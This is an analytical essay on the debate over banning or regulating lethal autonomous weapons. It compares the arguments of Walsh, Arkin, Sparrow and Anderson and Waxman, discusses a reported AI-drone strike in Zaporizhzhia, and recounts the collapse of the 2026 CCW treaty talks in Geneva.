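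The figure does not support Walsh's forecast about machines. People chose these targets and approved the strikes, and the weapons killed whoever was nearby. A computer that fired the same missile at the same house would have killed the same people. To show that a computer would do worse, Walsh needed evidence about how it would choose targets. Arkin could cite the figure as a sign of how badly strikes can go under human control.

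Walsh's emphasis later changed. In the 2018 extract he predicted that the weapons would have "super-human accuracy and reflexes". Describing their appeal to armies, he wrote that they would not commit atrocities or violate IHL, but later in the extract he warned that they would not hesitate to commit atrocities, "even genocide". The two statements are consistent if he meant that robots obey every order exactly, including criminal ones. He was still using the older argument in about 2019, when he repeated the 2015 passage on effectiveness almost word for word, including the Drone Papers figure, in an essay for IDEES, a Catalan journal. By April 2023, in what appears to be his latest detailed statement on the subject, he was warning of swarms with superhuman speed and accuracy that only other autonomous systems could stop.

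The later position, that cheap, accurate weapons in large numbers are dangerous, is easier to defend than a prediction that robots will miss, because improvements in AI weaken only the prediction. Walsh expects one programmer to control hundreds or even thousands of these weapons.

An invented example shows how more accurate weapons could still kill more civilians. Suppose an army carries out 100 attacks a month with weapons that people guide. It hits the wrong target in 10% of attacks, and each mistake kills two civilians:

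100 × 0.10 × 2 = 20 civilian deaths a month

The army then buys autonomous weapons that hit the wrong target only 4% of the time. Because it no longer needs a pilot for each one, it carries out 400 attacks a month:

400 × 0.04 × 2 = 32 civilian deaths a month

Civilian deaths have risen by 60% even though the error rate has fallen by 60%. At these error rates, the new weapons save lives only if the army makes fewer than 250 attacks a month.

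Arkin could reply that the extra attacks might shorten the war, or replace shelling that would have killed more people. Either is possible, so a fair comparison would cover whole campaigns. Arkin's 2020 test also requires this, because a lower error rate per attack would not by itself prove that collateral damage had fallen.

### A weapon that can only call off an attack

In his most constructive reply, Walsh proposed a different kind of weapon to the British inquiry. A human operator would choose the target and fire, and the weapon could act on its own only to disengage if it identified that the target was not a legitimate military one. Walsh argued that this could reduce collateral damage while a person kept control of the initial choice.

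The rule is simple to write down:

Strike only if H ∧ ¬V

H means that a person has chosen the target and fired, and V means that the machine has called off the attack. The machine can cancel strikes that people have approved but can never add one.

Arkin suggested something similar in 2015, when he asked readers to consider machines "deciding when not to fire" and gave the example of cruise missiles that respond better to their surroundings. Unlike Walsh, however, Arkin would let a robot find a target that no person has seen and start the attack itself, provided that a human has ordered attacks on targets of that kind.

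Walsh's design depends less on the machine's judgment than a fully autonomous weapon does, so he can use it and still hold that machines cannot apply distinction. If the machine fails to detect a school bus, the operator's strike goes ahead as it would have without the machine. The same failure in a fully autonomous weapon could start an attack that no person would have chosen. The main danger is that operators will expect the machine to catch their mistakes, and so become careless and fire more often.

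The human choice may also become a formality. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that American forces attacked up to 1,000 targets a day in the 2026 war against Iran, which he cited as an example of the growing use of AI to generate targets. In the same AFP report, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked how to ensure that operators use their own judgment instead of rubber-stamping a machine's recommendations. Walsh's proposal doesn't include a way to ensure this.

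Jamming after launch does not disable the safeguard in Walsh's design, because the weapon can call off an attack with its own sensors and computer. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow described Ukrainian drones that, when jamming makes it impossible to keep a human in the loop, chase a person or tank an operator has designated. Such a drone would match Walsh's design if it could also break off the chase.

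The proposal fails if the target appears only after communications are lost. Sparrow noted in 2016 that a submarine has to avoid communicating before and during combat. An uncrewed submarine therefore could not get approval to attack a ship it had just detected, and under Walsh's rule it would have to leave the ship alone. Arkin sees the need to keep working when communications fail as one of the pressures pushing armies towards autonomy. A weapon that needed permission to attack would lose the ability to work without communications, and much of its speed.

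Walsh claims only that "most" of the benefits would remain under human control, and he is probably right about the benefits Arkin cares about. Missing a ship is a military loss, and it harms civilians only if the army then uses a cruder weapon. A weapon that can call off an attack could also have blocked the last shot in the Apache video, though like Arkin's robot it would first have had to recognise that the man was wounded.

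### Whether a machine should decide who dies

The International Committee of the Red Cross distinguishes objections based on the limits of technology from ethical objections that apply however capable the technology becomes, as The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) explains. Walsh makes both. In his 2018 book he wrote that people "give up an essential part of our humanity" when they let a machine decide whether someone should live, and he doubted that something without compassion or empathy was fit to make that choice.

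Arkin sees robots' lack of emotion as an advantage, but emotions can also save lives. Horowitz gives the example of a soldier who spares a lawful target because the man seems about to surrender, whereas a robot would follow its order. Arkin responds to the claim that war is an inherently human endeavour by saying that, if so, atrocities are too.

Sparrow argues that because Arkin's case rests on outcomes, it depends on consequentialism, the view that results alone make an act right or wrong, and that this is a controversial basis for the ethics of war. He imagines a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters and defends himself by saying that other soldiers typically kill three, an excuse nobody would accept. Sparrow concludes that soldiers owe civilians perfect compliance with the law, even though they seldom achieve it, and that an army should not field a machine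 it expects to fall short. But a commander who sends soldiers into a city can also expect some of them to break the law, so by Sparrow's standard sending soldiers would be as hard to justify as sending machines.

Sparrow's own objection, which draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is that a fighter must treat even an enemy as a person, and that this relationship is missing if a robot makes the decision to kill. He concedes that the robot may be only a tool of the officer who launches it, and that an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates does not know whom it will kill either.

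Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. People in many societies regard mutilating an enemy's corpse as a grave wrong because it expresses contempt, even though the dead man feels nothing. Sparrow thinks most people similarly see killing by robot as treating human beings like vermin, and that this is enough to justify a ban. He admits that the case is much weaker than opponents of the weapons might like. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024), an article in the journal Ethics and Armed Forces, dismisses such arguments as resting on "rather dubious premises".

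Walsh's appeal to the Martens clause also depends on what people think. In his IDEES essay he cited an Ipsos poll in which six in ten people across 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons, and he said that opposition had grown over two years. The poll is good evidence that the weapons are unpopular, but weaker evidence that they violate the clause. Some respondents may have objected because they expected the robots to kill the wrong people. If the robots proved reliable, those respondents might change their minds, but people who think no machine should ever decide to kill would have no reason to.

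Someone who holds that view must accept that if fully autonomous weapons did protect civilians better than any weapon under human control, refusing to use them would lead to more civilian deaths. Walsh's call-off weapon is valuable partly because it might remove the need to choose between human control and better protection for civilians.

### What happened in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Operators had sent the drone towards a particular station,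 and its software was reportedly trained to find propane tanks there. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

The evidence of autonomy comes from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation behind the story, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and that a group of about six flew without transmitting radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars each. The one in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could read its terrain images and the code for recognising targets. Reporters photographed two other drones, but the Times article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

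Sparrow doubts that the drone was fully autonomous, because people had chosen both the station and the kind of object to hit. He compares it to older weapons such as the Harpy, which flies around until it detects a radar. The strike still illustrates Walsh's fear of misuse well, because people chose to attack a petrol station, which is ordinarily a civilian object. More accurate software would have helped the drone reach the propane tanks, and that could have killed more people. Arkin's governor might have blocked the attack, but only if the Russian army had wanted to install one and had programmed it to protect petrol stations.

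The strike does not show whether autonomous drones kill more civilians than human-guided ones. Finding out would require counting attacks of both kinds, including those that harmed nobody, and comparing them in similar conditions. The published accounts describe a few deaths but contain very little about the number of attacks. Ukraine says Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukraine is testing AI systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the Ukrainian tests, but a drone without a radio link cannot transmit information about whom it has hit, and outside observers have little access to Crimea.

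According to AFP, autonomous weapons of this kind were still not widely used in November 2026. For years, the only large-scale military use of machine vision has been to keep a drone locked on a target that an operator has already picked. Most of the drones now killing people in Ukraine are therefore closer to the weapon Walsh would allow than to the one he wants to ban, but unlike the weapon he would allow, they have no reported ability to call off an attack.

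## Whether to ban, regulate or pause

Walsh and Arkin mostly argue about what autonomous weapons would do in a war. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman asked whether a treaty banning these weapons could work. They share Arkin's hope that machines might spare civilians, but much of their argument doesn't depend on anyone building such a machine.

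### Autonomy by small steps

Anderson and Waxman doubt that anyone will be able to point to the moment when a weapon becomes autonomous. In one of their examples, a small armed robot scouts ahead of infantry in a town. At first it looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to fire. In a later version, the robot starts the attack and the soldier can only veto it. A still later version fires by itself and asks permission only when it expects civilian harm above a certain level. If the enemy can jam the radio link, the army has a reason to remove it. Each change is small and has a sensible military purpose, but by the end people have almost no part in the decision to fire.

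A treaty would have to ban one of these versions and permit the one before it, and Anderson and Waxman expect that states will never agree on which version to ban. They also expect the states most likely to build the weapons to largely ignore a ban. The weapons use the same underlying technology as self-driving cars, so nobody can keep it from militaries.

Their last objection, which is close to Arkin's, is that if a treaty also forbids research, nobody will find out whether the weapons could have protected civilians. They think supporters of a ban must accept responsibility for that risk. *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014), which they wrote with a former head of the Israeli army's international law department, gives an example of how faster weapons could help. During the 2011 war in Libya, NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly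 too slow to hit moving vehicles accurately in towns full of civilians, so NATO asked the United States for drones. The less time passes between identifying a target and hitting it, the less likely a civilian is to get in the way. But those drones had pilots on the ground, so the example supports faster weapons more than autonomous ones.

Some opponents fear that leaders will go to war more readily if war costs fewer lives. Anderson and Waxman reply that anyone who withholds a protective weapon for this reason is using civilians as hostages to restrain politicians. Their reply is incomplete because the extra wars would also kill civilians. Whether the weapons saved lives overall would depend on how many more wars there were, which nobody can estimate with any confidence.

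### What existing law can do

Anderson and Waxman would rely on existing law. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers ask whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can aim it at a specific target, and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. A weapon does not fail either test merely because a machine picks the target.

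Distinction and proportionality then govern each use. A weapon that cannot tell a fighter from a civilian may be lawful against submarines but unlawful in a city. Anderson and Waxman suggest that careful armies could begin with crude rules, such as barring the weapon from firing if it detects any human within a set distance of the target. Such a weapon would not fire in many cases where the law allowed an attack, but its designers would not first have to make it capable of judging proportionality.

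The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway, and its lawyers have rejected some of them. Anderson and Waxman want the United States to tell other countries more about how it conducts these reviews, so that states gradually develop shared standards.

The obvious weakness is that each state reviews its own weapons, so nobody outside Russia could use Article 36 to stop the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia. Anderson and Waxman themselves predict that someone, perhaps in China or Russia, will sell a weapon that attacks whoever is shooting and ignores nearby civilians. They admit such a weapon is much easier to build than a lawful one. They hope shared standards will make selling it more diplomatically damaging, but a government willing to ignore a treaty would probably ignore a code of conduct too.

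Their point about enforcement therefore counts against both a ban and their own proposal. Their point about definitions counts mainly against a ban, because a lawyer can decide whether a particular weapon is safe to use in a particular place without deciding whether it is autonomous.

Anderson and Waxman also reject the claim that machines will never be able to obey the laws of war, which they think nobody can know. Stuart Russell, who presented the 2015 open letter with Walsh, later came somewhat closer to their view. He wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that he had come to see the campaign's focus on accidental targeting as a strategic mistake. A ban justified by the danger of an arms race keeps its purpose when the machines become more accurate, but it still has to define what it bans.

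### Phalanx and the Korean sentry gun

The philosopher Jai Galliott had once supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Two days after the open letter came out, he explained why he had changed his mind in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (Galliott, 2015). The Australian navy had used guns like the Phalanx for years. He wrote that these were killer robots by the letter's logic, yet nobody objected to them, because they operate far out at sea, where they pose almost no risk to civilians. He wanted states to use existing law to confine such weapons to similarly narrow circumstances.

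Walsh answered in The Conversation that the letter covered only offensive weapons and that the Phalanx is defensive. He added that a weapon can be banned even if it already exists. Armies had laid anti-personnel mines long before states agreed to ban them. He is right about this, and it refutes Galliott's argument as Galliott put it. It does not answer Anderson and Waxman, who object instead that the weapons change gradually.

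Walsh used the Samsung sentry gun in Korea as an example of a weapon he would ban. In August 2015 he wrote that South Korea was using it in the demilitarised zone, and that in automatic mode it would kill anyone within four kilometres who did not clearly raise their hands in surrender. In his October article on why states should ban killer robots, he wrote that the gun would kill anyone who stepped into the zone, and no longer mentioned the automatic mode or the exception for people who surrendered.

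The October version is misleading, because the gun would fire by itself only if its operators chose that mode. In 2013 Anderson and Waxman mentioned the gun only as a robot that South Korea might use near its border. The August version raises a different difficulty for Walsh, who was then arguing that robots cannot make the distinctions the laws of war require. A gun that recognises raised hands crudely makes one of those distinctions, though it might still shoot a man too badly hurt to lift his arms. Arkin, by contrast, thinks a border zone closed to civilians is a suitable place for such a gun.

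Walsh's choice also shows how hard it is to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. A gun fixed to a border post would ordinarily be called defensive, yet Walsh counts it as offensive and the Phalanx as defensive. The real difference is that the sentry gun shoots at people and the Phalanx mainly at missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* draws roughly this line, suggesting that a ban could exempt automatic systems whose sole purpose is to protect human life by shooting down incoming munitions. This exemption is clearer than one for "defensive" weapons, and Walsh could adopt it without giving up anything he wants.

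Galliott also argued that no robot can really kill without human intervention, since people program it and a commander decides to use it. Walsh called this false and cited the sentry gun's automatic mode. Galliott counted everything people had done before the robot was switched on as intervention, while Walsh counted only what they did at the moment of firing. In Galliott's sense, even a landmine kills with human intervention, so his argument helps decide who is responsible for a death but not whether states should allow the weapon.

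### Whether a treaty needs a definition

On 29 July 2015, the day after the letter came out, CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, argued that states would first have to agree on what an autonomous weapon is. At that year's UN meeting, some participants had counted systems already in service as autonomous weapons, while Britain argued that such weapons "do not and may never" exist. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's university press, Cook argues that much of the dispute over whether the weapons are legal and wise comes from unstated disagreement about what "autonomous" means.

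Walsh answered in 2023 that diplomats could settle on an informal line, as they do for nuclear weapons. Treaties have drawn lines across a continuum before. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which Anderson and Waxman cite, banned some munitions weighing less than 400 grams.

But a drone's autonomy is harder to check than the weight of a shell, the number of missiles or the amount of uranium. A drone that waits for an operator's command may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could turn the first into the second overnight. An informal definition could help honest governments understand what they had promised, but it would not help an inspector catch a dishonest one.

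One objection to a ban is that it would leave law-abiding countries defenceless. Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, called the proposal "unrealistic and dangerous" in 2015. Tegmark (2015), in *Wallace defends AI weapons*, thanked him for making the arguments publicly and announced a reply that Tegmark had written with Russell and Walsh. The open letter did not ask one side to give up its weapons while its enemies kept theirs, which is when a ban would be most dangerous. A treaty binds every state that joins it, and a government can refuse to join until its rivals do.

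A treaty binds all its parties, but it comes close to unilateral disarmament if one of them cheats and the others cannot tell. The nuclear powers accepted limits on their missiles partly because they could check each other's compliance, and nobody has shown how to check a drone's software in the same way. Walsh can still argue that an unverified ban is better than none, but he then has to rely on stigma to make states comply.

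### Lasers, mines and gas

Galliott called UN bans "virtually useless" and told readers to ask anyone who had lost a leg to a recently laid mine. Walsh replied with a list of bans he thinks have worked. He relies most on the bans on blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and chemical weapons.

The ban on blinding lasers has held best. China and the United States had developed such lasers before it took effect in 1998, and in 2015 Walsh wrote that no arms company would sell one. Armies gave up little, though, since a soldier close enough to blind an enemy can usually shoot him. Anderson and Waxman can also claim the case as a success for national weapons reviews, since they report that Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s.

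Mines are more useful, because they are cheap and a country with a long border can use them to slow an invasion without posting soldiers along all of it. Anderson and colleagues point out that many mines are also crude autonomous weapons, because they explode on contact with no human command. The 1997 Ottawa Treaty is therefore the closest precedent for what Walsh wants. In August 2015 he credited it with the destruction of 46 million mines, and in October he put the number at 40 million. Either way, the treaty saved many people from losing their legs. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving because they feared a Russian attack.

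Chemical weapons fall in between. Gas can kill large numbers of unprotected people, but it drifts with the wind and does much less harm to troops with masks. Walsh admits that states have broken the ban but argues that stigma has limited the use of gas. Anderson and Waxman, who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, agree that the prohibition of poison gas has been largely effective. The prohibition did not stop Syria's government from using sarin on civilians in 2013.

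Anderson and Waxman add two cases that Walsh leaves out, submarines and military aircraft. States tried to restrict both, but the prohibitions eroded because the weapons gave too great an advantage, and only rules about how to use them survived.

These cases suggest that a ban lasts when armies can do without the weapon. Walsh's own forecasts weaken his case for a ban. If autonomous weapons have superhuman speed and accuracy, and only other autonomous weapons can stop them, as he predicts, they are more like submarines than blinding lasers. A country that believed him would be reluctant to give them up unless it was sure that its enemies had done so too.

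Walsh argues that even a partly effective ban would be worth having, and the record on mines supports him. He expects a ban to work partly by making arms companies unwilling to sell the weapons, as they are with blinding lasers. This may be harder with drones. The drones Russia tested in Zaporizhzhia ran on cheap Nvidia minicomputers, and a company that makes small computers for all kinds of customers has less reason to fear the stigma of a banned weapon than one that makes only weapons.

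### Rules and pauses short of a ban

States could also adopt new rules without prohibiting the weapons. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, proposes a framework based on the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which restricts how armies may use most mines without outlawing them. Regulation avoids part of the problem of definition, because a rule about where and for how long a weapon may operate applies to the robot scout at every stage of its development. States need not decide at which stage it became autonomous. Such a rule would be no easier to enforce than a ban.

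In the 2019 roadmap, *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, experts with opposing views tried to find a policy they could all support. It opens by acknowledging that the weapons could fundamentally change humanity's relationship with violence in war, and that AI could improve compliance with the laws of war and reduce harm to noncombatants. Walsh and Arkin could both accept these statements without conceding much, since the 2015 letter had already granted that AI could make battlefields safer, and Arkin had always said that the weapons needed regulation. The roadmap placed a pre-emptive treaty and better compliance with existing law at opposite ends of a range of options, and found no international consensus on any of them.

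Arkin favors a moratorium over a pre-emptive ban. In a talk transcribed by the UNSW Centre for Ideas, he said he did not know what such a ban would mean, because he did not know what it would cover. A moratorium has the same problem, since states would have to agree on which weapons to stop fielding. They would also need a way to detect cheating. The advantage of a moratorium is that states could let it lapse for some robots if research showed that those robots did protect civilians, whereas a permanent treaty would need an amendment.

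### The American directive

The United States adopted a policy on these weapons in November 2012, in Pentagon Directive 3000.09. According to Anderson and Waxman, the directive sets guidelines to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", with special requirements for autonomous weapons. It also provides for training troops to judge whether an autonomous system suits a particular battlefield.

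Each camp has read the directive as support for its own position. In 2015 Walsh listed the Pentagon among the supporters of a ban, at least "for the time being". Arkin called the policy a "quasi moratorium" in 2018. As he understood it, the Pentagon had committed not to develop or deploy certain weapons, mostly those aimed at people, for ten years unless very senior officials approved. He said he had reason to think approval might be easier to get than the wording suggested. Anderson and Waxman see the directive as a good start on the kind of regulation they want.

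Their reading fits best, because a rule that lets officials approve one weapon at a time is a licensing procedure, even if they have not yet issued a licence. The Pentagon revised the directive in 2023 and kept the requirement for senior approval. A future administration can change the policy without asking Congress or any other country. This is convenient for the Pentagon, and it is also why Walsh wants a treaty.

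### Geneva, November 2026

The 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for a conference that could have opened negotiations on such a treaty. More than 100 states wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. A clear majority backed a slower version with a 2028 deadline.

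The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block any decision. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reported that Russia held up the conference on its first day with a dispute over observers' rights. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that by Thursday evening delegates had put the text's main provisions in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. On Friday the proposed treaty became a "framework protocol", and nobody seemed able to explain the term.

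At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft asked states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. Its chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The conference adopted this version shortly before five.

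States therefore have until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that may or may not be legally binding. Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia, because American diplomats also worked to weaken the text. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, also lists Israel as an opponent of a binding treaty. The Chinese service of Russia's state news agency was more positive, reporting in *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 2026) that all the parties had agreed to draw up rules within two years. It quoted the conference's president as saying that the work would establish which weapons the laws of war prohibit and which they allow under regulation.

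Walsh's side did not get the binding treaty with prohibitions that he has wanted since 2015. The result is closer to what Anderson and Waxman recommended in 2013, when they warned against hurrying into a binding protocol before trying less formal processes. But they also wanted states to be open about how they review their weapons, and the wording adopted in Geneva does not commit anyone to that. It also includes nothing like Arkin's moratorium, so armies may go on developing and using the weapons while diplomats discuss them.

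Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to negotiate it outside the CCW. Supporters of the ban on mines did this in the 1990s, when CCW members would agree only to restrictions, and produced the Ottawa Treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could begin to build the stigma that Walsh hopes for, and Russia could not veto it. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) argued that a treaty's effectiveness would depend mainly on whether the United States joined the negotiations and persuaded other military powers to do the same. The United States was among the countries resisting a treaty in Geneva.
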